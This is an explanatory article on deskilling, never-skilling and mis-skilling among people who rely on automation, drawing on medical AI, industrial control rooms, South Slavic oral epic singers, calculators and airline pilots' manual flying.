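# Deskilling and never-skilling in scientists and professionals who rely on automation

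## How automation takes over skills, and two ways people end up without them

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task. Never-skilling is the failure to develop a skill because a machine did the task during the years when the person would have learned it. The term "deskilling" comes from the sociology of factory and office work in the 1970s. "Never-skilling" spread through medical journals from 2025, as hospitals brought in artificial intelligence (AI) to interpret scans, draft notes and suggest diagnoses. Both terms refer to unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does the task without the machine. Unassisted performance matters wherever somebody still has to check the machine's output, take over when it fails, or handle a case its designers didn't foresee. Losing a skill that nobody will need again may do no harm.

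### From doing the task to watching it

For example, before software can read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, somebody has to codify the task. Engineers can write rules about the width and height of each wave, or they can train software on thousands of traces that cardiologists have labelled. Training on labelled traces doesn't require cardiologists to explain how they read them, so it can capture some tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by doing and find hard to put in writing.

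The software then performs the task and prints a suggested diagnosis on the trace. The doctor who used to work out the diagnosis now confirms or corrects it. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a move from hands-on decisions to an oversight role. Oversight still takes work, but a doctor who confirms a printed answer need not search the trace, hold two or three explanations in mind and choose between them. Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool cognitive offloading. The doctor therefore gets less practice, even when reading as many traces as before. Doctors who had the skill gradually lose it, and their juniors don't develop it.

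Clinicians interviewed about ECG software for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025) described both deskilling and never-skilling, without using either term. One feared that doctors would "stop practising interpretation", and another spoke of worries about juniors "born into that system". Nobody had tested these fears, but they illustrate well how automation could lead to both outcomes.

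The steps can also reinforce one another. Natali and colleagues noticed that some papers treat over-reliance on AI as a cause of deskilling, while others treat it as a consequence. It can be both, because a doctor who relies on automated output practises less and then has more reason to rely on it.

This sequence does not always end in a loss of skill. Some people still do the task by hand often enough to stay good at it, and some forms of checking require nearly the same reasoning as the task itself. Natali and colleagues add that AI can serve as a training tool, and that physicians may gain new skills in supervising it. The important question is therefore how much practice people still get after they move to supervision, and the answer probably varies by task.

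### Braverman's factories and Bainbridge's control rooms

Harry Braverman, an American writer and former coppersmith, gave the classic account of deskilling in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). His argument was about management at least as much as machinery. Under the engineer Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", managers studied what skilled workers did, collected that knowledge in a planning office, and handed it back as instructions. Planning the work and carrying it out became separate jobs. This made labour cheaper, because employers paid skilled rates only for the work that required skill. It also made labour easier to control, because workers no longer knew things their managers didn't.

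Numerically controlled machine tools were one of his cases. A machinist used to study a drawing and decide the order and speed of the cuts. With numerical control, a programmer makes those decisions in an office, and the machinist loads the metal and watches the machine run.

Deskilling in Braverman's sense happens mostly to jobs, whereas the medical writers of 2025 mean something that happens to people. One can happen without the other. A machinist who moves to a numerically controlled lathe has a less skilled job on the first morning, but he still has all his own skill, though he may lose it later. Some jobs also move in the opposite direction from the one Braverman described. Attewell and Rule (1984) looked at computers in the workplace, reported both deskilling and upgrading, and found it difficult to say which was more common.

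In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of industrial plants tend to regard operators as unreliable and so automate as much as they can. This leaves operators to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, monitor the system, and take over when it goes wrong. Operators have to take over when the plant is in an unusual state, which requires more skill than usual, but they have had less practice than operators used to get.

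Bainbridge identified two kinds of loss among operators who monitor automated systems. Their manual control skills deteriorate without use, so a once experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may in effect be inexperienced. Their knowledge of the plant also suffers, because people recall most readily what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and operators who only monitor get little chance to do either.

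Bainbridge's warning about the future described never-skilling forty-two years before medical journals took up the word. The supervisors of automated plants in her day had once run such plants by hand. The new systems were "riding on their skills", and nobody could expect later generations of operators to have them. The problem is easy to miss because a plant has its most skilled supervisors in the first years after automation, so the safety record of those years reflects an ability that the organisation has stopped producing. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

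The same split between generations has reappeared in medicine. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026) treats never-skilling as a more fundamental concern than deskilling for clinicians who train while AI already does the routine work.

### Three terms and where they came from

Medical writers usually add a third term, mis-skilling, which means learning a machine's errors or biases as if they were correct practice. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, gives the example of a learner who absorbs a biased association between a diagnosis and a patient's race or gender, then repeats it when reasoning alone. Mis-skilling is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. But automation bias occurs only while someone is using the machine, and mis-skilling persists after they stop.

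Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, makes a similar distinction between accounts in which a skill fades from disuse and accounts in which dependence on the machine distorts judgement. Germenis adds that when medicine redefines its disease categories, a doctor may keep a skill in full but find that it no longer fits the cases, a problem that more practice would not solve.

Sources disagree about who introduced the three terms together. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, credits Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on AI-drafted clinical notes, credits Abdulnour and colleagues with identifying the three risks. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, describe a "triad of skill failure" and cite four papers for it.

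*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, defined all three terms in a single sentence. It was out by 20 August 2025, when UCSF, where Boscardin teaches, announced it on its *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* page. Berzin and Topol's one-page piece in The Lancet, *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, is dated about eight weeks later, 18 October 2025, and Pakenham-Walsh (2025) posted extracts from it to a health forum the same day. Abdulnour and colleagues may not have coined the terms, because their sentence cites an earlier work.

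*AI-induced deskilling in medicine*, a review by Natali and colleagues published on 27 August 2025, paired deskilling with "upskilling inhibition", the loss of opportunities to acquire new or advanced skills. This term is broader than never-skilling because it also covers competent specialists who miss the chance to improve.

Greengrass makes a related point about illness scripts, which are doctors' organised mental pictures of how particular diseases present. A senior physician may have hundreds of these and still lack the one for a rare condition. If AI supplies the answer before the physician has tried to tell that condition apart from similar ones, the physician may never form the script. Greengrass calls this script-level never-skilling and suspects, though nobody has yet tested this, that it is most common where it does the most harm, because doctors ask for the most help with the unfamiliar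 cases they could learn the most from.

### How a learner might fail to form the skill

Ke, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave never-skilling its fullest treatment so far in *AI-Induced Never-Skilling in Medical Education*, a perspective article in Nature Medicine. They propose that it happens through three processes, which Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, summarises:

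- **Competency acquisition failure.** The AI supplies the answers, so the student never has to develop the reasoning that would produce them.
- **Calibration deficit.** The student does not learn when to trust an output and when to verify it some other way.
- **Metacognitive erosion.** The student stops monitoring their own reasoning and no longer recognises when they are unsure.

These processes plausibly make each other worse. A student needs some independent idea of the right diagnosis to notice that a suggested one is wrong, and a student who never learned the reasoning has none. They then trust an answer based on how fluent it sounds. Without the habit of noticing their own doubt, they also have no reason to ask someone.

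The case for this is still mostly theoretical. As Quinn describes it, Ke and colleagues build on established learning research, including work on "desirable difficulties", the finding that making learning harder can also make it last. Their early empirical signs come from outside the clinic.

"Erosion" may also be the wrong word for beginners. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Cleary and others in which 157 first-year medical students examined virtual patients, and 95 to 98 per cent overestimated their performance. Those students had little accurate self-monitoring to erode. If AI harms beginners, it probably does so by removing the failures from which they would have learned how much they did not know.

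### A worked example

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let S stand for a person's unassisted skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Each month practice adds to it and forgetting takes some away:

rate of change of S per month = p(1 − S) − 0.02S

Here p reflects how much useful practice the person gets. The factor (1 − S) means that practice helps most when there is most left to learn. The term 0.02S means that skill fades at 2 per cent a month, so a person who stopped practising would lose half of it in just under three years. Skill settles where gain and loss balance, at S = p/(p + 0.02). For someone who does the task by hand every day, p = 0.10 and skill settles at 0.10/0.12, or about 0.83.

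Now suppose that automation cuts p to 0.01, because supervising the machine gives only a tenth of the practice. The settling level drops to 0.01/0.03, or 0.33. The gap between a person's current skill and that level shrinks by a factor of e^(−(p + 0.02)t) over t months, which gives these values:

| Person | Practice (p) | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, starting at 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
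| Expert, starting at 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Novice, starting at 0 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Novice, starting at 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The expert's skill falls by 0.15 in the first year, which colleagues might not notice. The novice ends that year 0.54 below the level they would have reached by practicing manually. After ten years, the two are almost equally skilled.

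The outcome depends heavily on the value of p under supervision. If checking the machine's work gave half as much practice as doing the task, p would be 0.05 and the expert's skill would settle at 0.71. That would be a modest loss, perhaps worth accepting in return for a good machine. People who disagree about how serious deskilling is often disagree about this value of p, which hardly anyone has measured.

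The equation's largest omission is a person's past skill. It uses only current skill, so a surgeon who has declined to 0.35 would improve exactly as slowly as a trainee who had just reached 0.35 for the first time. But people usually relearn faster than they first learned. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 by memorising lists of nonsense syllables and timing how long he took to relearn them. Relearning took about a third less time after a day and about a fifth less after a month. He tested only himself, on meaningless material, but later memory research points the same way. Greengrass summarises it as showing that people can quickly relearn even material they can neither recall nor recognise, and that disuse commonly weakens access to a memory more than the memory itself. A deskilled expert may therefore be closer to recovery than a low test score suggests. Greengrass predicts that this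 holds for clinicians who have worked with AI for years, but no result yet supports the prediction.

The single decay rate is another simplification. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) pooled 53 articles on trained skills that people had stopped using, and found that losses grew with time and were larger for cognitive tasks than for physical ones. A single rate also doesn't show what form a loss takes. Greengrass expects that a doctor whose diagnostic skill is fading will first confuse similar conditions, drifting towards the more familiar one. The model also leaves out mis-skilling, in which a person keeps practising but gets better at the wrong thing.

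People may also lose skills without noticing, and Macnamara and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI assistance might speed up this decay and hinder the development of new skills. People who stop doing a task know they are out of practice, but those who do it daily with an assistant keep seeing good results and have little reason to suspect a decline. The paper is theoretical and draws on earlier cognitive research, with no new experiment, so it gives a reason to look for hidden decay but does not show how much there is.

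### What a study has to measure

How well people do a task with the machine's help, their assisted performance, doesn't show how skilled they are. Suppose a machine gives the right answer in 95 cases out of 100, and that both the former expert at 0.68 and the novice at 0.10 accept whatever it produces. Both score 95, and they would still score 95 if their own skill doubled or vanished, because the score measures only the machine's accuracy. Assisted performance is the right measure of how patients fare this year while the system works. But anyone who uses it to judge skill can be misled by false proficiency, which is competent-looking assisted work by someone who performs poorly unassisted. Tsim and colleagues relay the case of a second-year resident whose AI-generated note was flawless in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain the reasoning in it.

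A study of deskilling needs to test the same people without the machine before they start using it and again afterwards, because a low score afterwards doesn't show a decline unless their earlier score is known. It also needs a comparison group that didn't use the machine over the same months, because changes in workload, patients and staffing can also affect scores.

Detecting never-skilling depends almost entirely on having a comparison group. Beginners have no earlier skill to lose, so a before-and-after test will usually show improvement even when the machine has held them back. In the worked example, the novice with the machine improves from 0 to 0.10, and the shortfall is visible only in comparison with the novice without it, who reaches 0.64.

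The remaining requirement is time, which is the easiest one for researchers to neglect. A person who does badly on the first day without the machine may have lost the skill, or may just be used to not trying as hard. Commenting on the finding that specialists detected fewer precancerous growths in unaided colonoscopies after AI came into use, a clinician quoted by The Hospitalist suggested that the software might be conditioning physicians to pay less active attention, as a driver may in a car with self-driving features.

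Repeated unassisted tests can help to tell these apart. Attention can come back within days, once people know that nothing else is monitoring the screen. A faded skill should return over weeks of practice, faster than a beginner would acquire it, while a skill that never formed should grow only at a beginner's pace. Greengrass proposes using this difference in speed to distinguish deskilling from never-skilling, since in severe cases the two can look identical on a single unaided test. In mis-skilling, the person's errors should resemble the machine's and persist until someone corrects them.

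Very little research on AI in medicine has met these conditions. Natali and colleagues included 22 papers in their systematic review of deskilling in healthcare. Six were interview studies, and sixteen were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. None of those designs tests clinicians with the software switched off. In July 2026 Laurah Turner, who directs AI work at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, told Cottingham that a clean, matched comparison "hasn't actually been done yet". Part of the difficulty is practical. To find out what its staff can do alone, a hospital must either examine real patients without software that it believes catches disease or build a bank of recorded cases.

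## Oral epics and hand calculation: two skills that older technologies displaced

Plato's *Phaedrus*, from about 370 BC, contains an early warning about never-skilling. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, Thamus replies that writing "will create forgetfulness in the learners' souls", because they will rely on written marks instead of their memories. He also expects readers to seem knowledgeable while knowing little, which is close to false proficiency.

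Writing displaced the skill of epic singing, and the pocket calculator displaced hand calculation. People who quote Plato on writing today often mean it as a joke at his expense, and follow it with the story of teachers who feared the calculator. Enough evidence survives about both skills to ask what people lost, whether anyone later needed it, and what they got in exchange.

### Composing a song while singing it

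Milman Parry, a Harvard classicist, went to Yugoslavia in the early 1930s to test his theories about how the Homeric poems were composed by studying a living oral tradition, as Harvard Library's *Milman Parry Collection of Oral Literature* explains. Until then he had written about oral poets without hearing one. According to Harvard Magazine's *Milman Parry*, he made two trips, totaling a year and a half, and recorded hundreds of singers. Most were illiterate, and they accompanied themselves on the gusle, a one-stringed bowed instrument. Parry died at 33, three months after finishing the fieldwork. His student Albert Lord continued it and set out the findings in *The Singer of Tales* (1960).

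*Singers*, a chapter of that book, describes farmers, cattle traders and coffee-house keepers who sang in the evenings for an audience that kept coming and going. They often sang ten to twenty ten-syllable lines a minute without having memorised the words. Lord reasoned that there were too many such men for all of them to be geniuses, so they must have shared a technique.

The smallest unit of the technique was the formula, a phrase that singers used again and again to express one idea in one metrical position. *The Formula*, another of Lord's chapters, gives the example of a singer who wants to set a scene in the town of Prilip. The epic line has a break after the fourth syllable, so there are three spaces he might need to fill:

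| Space in the line | Phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| First four syllables | *U Prilipu* | In Prilip |
| Last six syllables | *u Prilipu gradu* | In the city of Prilip |
| All ten syllables | *U Prilipu gradu bijelome* | In Prilip, that white city |

The names of the towns Travnik and Kladuša fit the same patterns. A singer who had absorbed a pattern could produce lines he had never heard, and Lord thought this ability mattered more than how many phrases the singer had picked up. He compared learning the patterns to the way children learn to speak.

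The next larger unit after the formula was the theme, a stock scene such as an assembly of lords, the arrival of a messenger or the writing of a letter. One short song by Sulejman Makić has six letters in its first 322 lines. A singer could give a theme a few lines or several hundred, depending on how long he thought his listeners would stay.

Learning all this took years. Lord divided the process into three stages, defined by what the singer could do rather than by his age. A boy typically began at about fourteen or younger by listening, and took in the stories, the names and the rhythm of the line. Next he practised alone or among friends. Šećo Kolić, who tended sheep as a boy, would hear a song in the evening and put it together again the next day on the mountain. This second stage ended when a singer could get through one whole song in front of a critical audience. In the third he added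 more songs and learned to ornament them. It ended when he could sing any story he heard and lengthen or shorten it as he liked, which quite a few singers never managed.

The best singer Parry met was Avdo Međedović, an illiterate butcher from near Bijelo Polje in Montenegro. In 1935 he dictated *The Wedding of Smailagić Meho*, which has more than 12,300 lines, about the length of the *Odyssey*. Another of his songs had 13,331 lines and would take eleven to twenty-two hours to sing at ordinary speed. He spread it over several days.

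Parry also tested Međedović by having another singer, Mumin Vlahovljak, perform a song of 2,294 lines that Međedović said he had never heard. Međedović did not know that Parry would ask him to repeat it. He then sang the same story in 6,313 lines, expanding the opening assembly from 176 lines to 558. Much of the extra material came from assembly scenes he already used in other songs. This was a single trial with an exceptional man, but it shows that the skill was not verbatim memory, because most of the lines he sang were not in the song he had heard.

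The singer Đemo Zogić told Parry's assistant that he had learned a song from Makić in one night and could sing it "word for word" twenty years later. Parry had recorded both men, and the two versions tell recognisably the same story in different words. Lord didn't think Zogić was lying. The singers had no clear notion of a word or a line as a unit, so "word for word" was an emphatic way of saying that the songs were alike.

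### How songbooks changed what young singers learned

Collectors had been printing these songs since Vuk Karadžić's first volume in 1814, but for a long time this hardly affected the singers, few of whom could read. Then schools spread, especially after the First World War, and schoolbooks and cheap pamphlets carried Karadžić's texts into the villages. Lord's *Writing and Oral Tradition* describes how young people who could read began memorising songs from the books. They came to think of a song as having one correct text, so they tried to memorise the songs they heard from older singers as well. They learned to reproduce songs but not to compose them. Lord considered the oral process in Yugoslavia "nearly dead" by the time he wrote.

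Older unlettered singers heard the same books and kept singing as before. Međedović had learned *The Wedding of Smailagić Meho* from a songbook that a fellow butcher slowly read aloud to him, and he treated the 2,160-line printed version as he would any other singer's performance. Lord was therefore describing never-skilling with very little deskilling, since the songbooks kept beginners from acquiring the skill but left it intact in experienced singers. A songbook supplied a finished song, so a beginner could perform without learning to compose, even though the book did not compose for him as a machine might.

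Lord looked for the effect in the texts themselves. In *The Influence of a Fixed Text*, an essay from 1967, he compared songs in Parry's collection with the printed versions that Karadžić had taken down from a singer called Tešan Podrugović about a century earlier. He discussed three singers in detail:

| Singer | Could he read? | Lines in the printed song | Lines in his version | Match with the printed song |
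|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milovan Vojičić | Yes | 197 | 198 | 116 lines identical, 79 very close |
| Ilija Mandarić | Yes | 281 | 312 | About half of the first 100 lines identical or very close |
| Stanko Pižurica | No | 197 | 305 | No lines completely identical |

The pattern fits Lord's account, but three singers can only illustrate it. Vojičić wrote his version out and mailed it to Parry, which is a different task from singing in a coffee house. Pižurica told a substantially different story about the same hero, so he had little reason to use the same lines. Mandarić could read and knew the printed song, yet he recast much of it in his own formulas, so he does not fit a simple division between singers who compose and singers who reproduce.

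A larger gap in the evidence is that the collectors recorded the youngest singers least, though never-skilling should show up in that group. Villagers sent the collectors to the most admired singers, who tended to be old, and *The Formula* remarks that nobody had made a special study of the youngest. In 1934 and 1935, Parry also avoided singers who had learned from printed collections. Lord's claim about the young therefore depends on what he saw and heard in the field, and he had no count of how many could still compose.

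He also attributed the decline to the loss of audiences. Once people can read, they look for stories in books and stop coming to hear the singer. The Muslim landowners who had once paid singers were also losing their wealth. Ahmet Musović, who had kept singers in his house every Ramazan, lost everything in the wars of 1912 and went from town to town singing for money himself. A young man with no audience gets little practice, however he thinks about texts. Either cause leads to never-skilling, but a teacher could correct a mistaken idea about texts much more easily than bring back an audience.

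### Finnegan's objection and the Vedic reciters

Lord concluded from this that oral and written composition were "contradictory and mutually exclusive", that no poet could practise both at the same time, and that nobody who lost the oral technique ever regained it.

Ruth Finnegan, an anthropologist who had studied storytelling in Sierra Leone, disputed the sharp divide. In *Composition*, a chapter of her book *Oral Poetry* (1977), she questioned whether there is any single mode of oral composition. The South Slavic method is one of several. Somali poets, for instance, produced fixed texts without writing. They often worked on a poem for hours or days before anyone heard it, and reciters then learned it by heart and were expected to keep to the poet's words. Finnegan also noted that in many societies oral and written poetry have existed side by side and borrowed from each other.

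Some living traditions support her. Basque *bertsolaris* improvise rhymed verses for an audience on a subject they have just heard, and they are as literate as anyone else in the Basque Country. Many learned the art in dedicated schools. The Xhosa poet David Yali-Manisi published written verse and also improvised praise poems on request. Neither case involves epics of 12,000 lines, so Lord could reply that the hardest version of the skill is still incompatible with literacy, but literate people can evidently learn to compose aloud.

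Lord's own history supports the same conclusion. The southern Slavs had a written literature from the ninth century, but it did not change the form of their oral epics until the nineteenth. In practice, Lord blamed the belief that a song has one correct text, which he found in some singers who couldn't read. Finnegan's criticism therefore weakens Lord's general rule more than it weakens his account of what happened in Yugoslavia.

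Vedic recitation, by contrast, has survived more than two thousand years of writing. The Vedas are the oldest Hindu scriptures, and the *Rigveda* alone has over a thousand hymns. Students start as children and learn the verses by ear from a teacher, including the pitch accents. They then recite the same words in set patterns. If four successive words are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, one pattern runs *ab*, *bc*, *cd*. A harder one begins *ab*, *ba*, *abc*, *cba*, *abc* and then moves along by one word. A student who drops or swaps a word will usually break the pattern, and the teacher will hear it.

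Writing threatened Vedic recitation less than it threatened epic singing, since a reciter aims to reproduce a fixed text anyway. Printed books made much other memorising seem pointless, but reciters kept memorising because they believed that the correct sound was part of the ritual, and families and schools went on training children to produce it. Even so, only thirteen of more than a thousand branches of recitation survive, according to UNESCO, which recognised Vedic chanting as part of the world's intangible heritage.

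In the forum discussion *Does literacy remove your ability to be a bard*, the opening post treats the loss of the epic singers' skill mainly as a loss of memory. Commenters reply that the singers remembered an outline and found the words as they went, much as people do with a long joke. One commenter, who has read far more than any bard could have remembered, asks whether there is any reason to want the skill. The original poster agrees that literacy is the better skill to have, but was surprised to learn that there had been a trade-off.

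That seems right for nearly everybody, with scholars of Homer the main exception. Parry's comparison persuaded him that the Homeric poems were oral compositions. *Orality and Literacy* reports that many regard his and Lord's work as the most successful answer to the question of how the poems were composed, though classicists still argue about the details. If Parry had gone a few decades later, he would have found far fewer men to record. The surviving material includes about 3,500 aluminium discs, by the Harvard Gazette's count. They preserve the songs, but nobody can learn from them as they could from a living singer.

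### Multiplying with logarithms

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised a team to produce a huge new set of mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into instructions and starting values, and sixty to eighty people filled in the numbers by adding and subtracting. Prony had separated planning from execution without using any machine, a division that Braverman later described in factories. Observatories, armies and aircraft laboratories employed rooms of human computers for another century and a half.

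Engineers, navigators and schoolchildren used the tables that such people produced. A common logarithm is the power to which 10 must be raised to give a number, so the logarithm of 100 is 2. Multiplying two numbers means adding their powers of ten, which turns a long multiplication into a short addition. To multiply 47.3 by 286 with a four-figure table, a person would:

1. **Estimate the answer.** 50 times 300 is 15,000, so the result should have five digits.
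2. **Look up the logarithms.** The table gives 0.6749 for 4.73 and 0.4564 for 2.86. Since 47.3 is ten times 4.73, its logarithm is 1.6749. In the same way, 286 has the logarithm 2.4564.
3. **Add them.** 1.6749 + 2.4564 = 4.1313.
4. **Convert back.** A table of antilogarithms gives 1.353 for 0.1313. The 4 in front means multiplying by 10,000, so the answer is 13,530.

The exact product is 13,527.8, so the method is right to four figures. A slide rule does the same thing with lengths instead of numbers. Its scales are logarithmic, and the user adds two lengths by sliding one scale along another. It gives the digits 1, 3 and 5 but no decimal point, so users had to estimate the size of every answer to tell whether it was, say, 13.5 or 13,500.

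People who were good at hand calculation had also handed part of the work over to tables. Someone using a table no longer did the long multiplication, and few users could have calculated its entries from scratch. Logarithms were an earlier case of cognitive offloading, and astronomers welcomed them in the 1610s because they saved labour.

Mechanical calculators began taking over office arithmetic in the late nineteenth century, and electronic computers took over large scientific calculations after the Second World War. Some human computers became programmers, including six women the US Army chose from its own computing staff to program ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. In 1972 Hewlett-Packard began selling the HP-35, a pocket calculator with built-in logarithms and trigonometric functions. Slide-rule manufacture collapsed within a few years, and schools stopped teaching students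 to multiply with logarithm tables.

Before his orbital flight in 1962, the astronaut John Glenn asked that Katherine Johnson, a NASA mathematician who had started as a human computer, check the electronic computer's trajectory figures. She worked through the same equations on a desk calculating machine, and her figures matched. Glenn could ask for this because NASA still employed people who had learned the work before computers did it. Today an engineer would probably check such a result with a second, independently written program. This works well for arithmetic, which is a large part of why so few people have missed hand calculation.

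### What calculators did to arithmetic in schools

Cheap calculators reached classrooms in the 1970s, and many parents and teachers feared that children would never learn arithmetic. Researchers tested this far more thoroughly than anyone has tested most kinds of never-skilling. They compared classes that used calculators with classes that didn't, and often tested both groups without calculators.

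Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, combined 79 research reports. Pupils who could use calculators during tests scored much higher on basic operations and problem solving than pupils working on paper. In tests without calculators, pupils who had used them alongside ordinary lessons kept up their paper-and-pencil skills, and average pupils improved. The exception was the fourth grade (age nine or ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average pupils. American children of that age are typically still learning multi-digit multiplication and long division, so this may be a small case of never-skilling, though one odd result among many grades could also be chance.

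In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels in Precollege Mathematics Classes* (2003), Aimee Ellington repeated the analysis with 54 newer studies. Operational and problem-solving skills improved when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no case where calculators had hindered skill development. She also called for more research on whether pupils retained what they had learned.

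Later researchers have mostly agreed. Jeremy Hodgen, Colin Foster, Rachel Marks and colleagues (2018) reviewed mathematics teaching for England's Education Endowment Foundation and concluded that calculators do not generally harm pupils' arithmetic skills. They still advised against daily use in primary school and favoured more frequent access for older pupils.

These findings are good evidence that calculators in a classroom do not by themselves ruin children's arithmetic. But most of the children kept practising on paper, and Hembree and Dessart's favourable result is explicitly about calculators used alongside traditional instruction. In terms of the earlier model, the lessons kept *p*, the amount of useful practice, fairly high.

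During the 1990s, Dutch schools adopted textbooks that gave less weight to the standard written methods of arithmetic. Marian Hickendorff, Willem Heiser, Kees van Putten and Norman Verhelst (2009), in *Solution Strategies and Achievement in Dutch Complex Arithmetic*, compared how pupils at the end of primary school tackled hard division problems in the national assessments of 1997 and 2004. By 2004, fewer pupils used traditional long division and more wrote down no working, which was a less accurate approach. Overall performance had also fallen. The study concerned a change in teaching and did not test calculators, so it provides little direct evidence about them, but it suggests that written arithmetic needs continued practice.

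### How far the calculator analogy goes

Thamus and the parents who worried about calculators predicted that people would stop acquiring a skill and that this would be bad. The first prediction came true. Young South Slavic singers stopped learning to compose, and hardly any student today can multiply with a logarithm table. The second largely failed, because few people later needed these skills and the replacements were better. People who argue that worries about newer machines are equally mistaken, because nothing terrible happened after writing and calculators, mix up these two predictions. Whether losing the ability to read an ECG or land an aircraft would also do little harm depends on those tasks and can't be settled from the history of slide rules.

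Calculators are also an unusually favourable case. They almost never get the arithmetic wrong, so most mistakes come from the user pressing the wrong key or choosing the wrong operation. A rough estimate will catch many of these, and is much easier than the full calculation. By contrast, a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis may need nearly all the skill required to make one. Calculator users also still decide what to calculate, whereas an AI system that can prove a theorem may choose the method as well.

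People often miss a calculator's errors, even when checking is easy. For *When Calculators Lie* (2019), Mark LaCour, Norma Cantú and Tyler Davis gave college students an on-screen calculator programmed to show wrong answers on some problems. In the first experiment the wrong answers were 15 per cent too high, and very few students showed any suspicion. The researchers then made some errors much larger and had the calculator show wrong signs on other problems. Students were more likely to notice errors if they had better numerical skills or if their problems described concrete situations. An incentive for good performance made students more accurate overall but no more suspicious. The experiments had no comparison group that had grown up without calculators, so they cannot show whether years of calculator use caused the inattention.

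People who use the analogy also tend to choose examples that ended well. Celestial navigation is a less comfortable example. A navigator measures the height of stars with a sextant and works out the ship's position from an almanac and printed tables. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning had made the skill look obsolete. It brought the course back in 2015 because officers had begun to worry that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals. Reviving it was fairly easy, since the method was in textbooks and merchant officers still learned it for their licences.

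## Airline pilots and manual flying

Unlike the US Naval Academy, which dropped celestial navigation, airlines have kept manual flying. Pilots learn to fly by hand before they join an airline, and they still have to do it in regular simulator checks. On an ordinary flight, though, a pilot may fly by hand for only a few minutes after take-off and before landing. Their position is similar to that of Bainbridge's plant operators, who got little practice at the work they would have to do in an emergency. Pilots are unusually easy to study, because researchers can switch off a simulator's automation without putting anyone at risk.

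### What the automation does

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) divides manual flying into hand-eye skills and cognitive skills. Airliners have automation for both. The flight director calculates how far to raise the nose or bank the wings and shows the result on the pilot's display. The autopilot moves the controls to match, and the autothrottle sets the engine power.

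The flight-management computer does most of the navigation. Before departure, the pilots enter the route as a list of points, with courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position, and directs it from each point to the next. A separate alerting system reports equipment failures and recommends remedies for many of them.

The pilots still enter and check the route, choose the automatic modes, talk to air traffic control and decide how to handle bad weather. They fly the take-off by hand, and usually the landing. In between, they should monitor the automation closely enough to notice a mistake, and they have to take over if it disconnects.

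Pilots can also fly by hand to different degrees. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but follows the flight director moves the controls without having to work out the corrections. Flying on "raw data" means flying without the flight director too. Of the 16 pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues, 11 at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off, but only 2 practised on raw data.

### Recent practice and precise flying

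Ebbatson tested 66 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator for *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009). Each pilot flew an approach through cloud with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They followed an instrument landing system (ILS), whose radio beams show whether the aircraft is left or right of the runway's centreline and above or below the correct descent path. They still couldn't see the runway at the end of the approach, so they had to climb away on the remaining engine. Ebbatson and three colleagues published a journal article on the work in 2010.

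Examiners rated the handling of 78 per cent of the pilots as desirable and that of the other 22 per cent as tolerable but notably weaker. Total flying hours did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance, but recent practice did correlate significantly with some measures. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month (the average was three) made gentler control movements and held a steadier speed. After allowing for total hours, the correlation between recent manual approaches and variation in speed was −0.44. But these pilots did not follow the ILS beams significantly more closely.

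Ebbatson tested dozens of measures, so some of the weaker correlations may be due to chance. A more serious problem is that pilots partly choose how often to fly by hand. Good pilots may switch off the autopilot more often because they are comfortable without it, so practice may be only part of the explanation.

Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reduced this problem by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them very different amounts of practice. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), they tested 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, reprinted the averages for the four groups:

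| Group | Pilots | Total flight hours | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich lasting about ten minutes, without autopilot or flight director, in gusty wind with cloud down to 270 feet. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ILS beams than short-haul pilots, even though the long-haul captains had the most total experience. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours or time since flight school.

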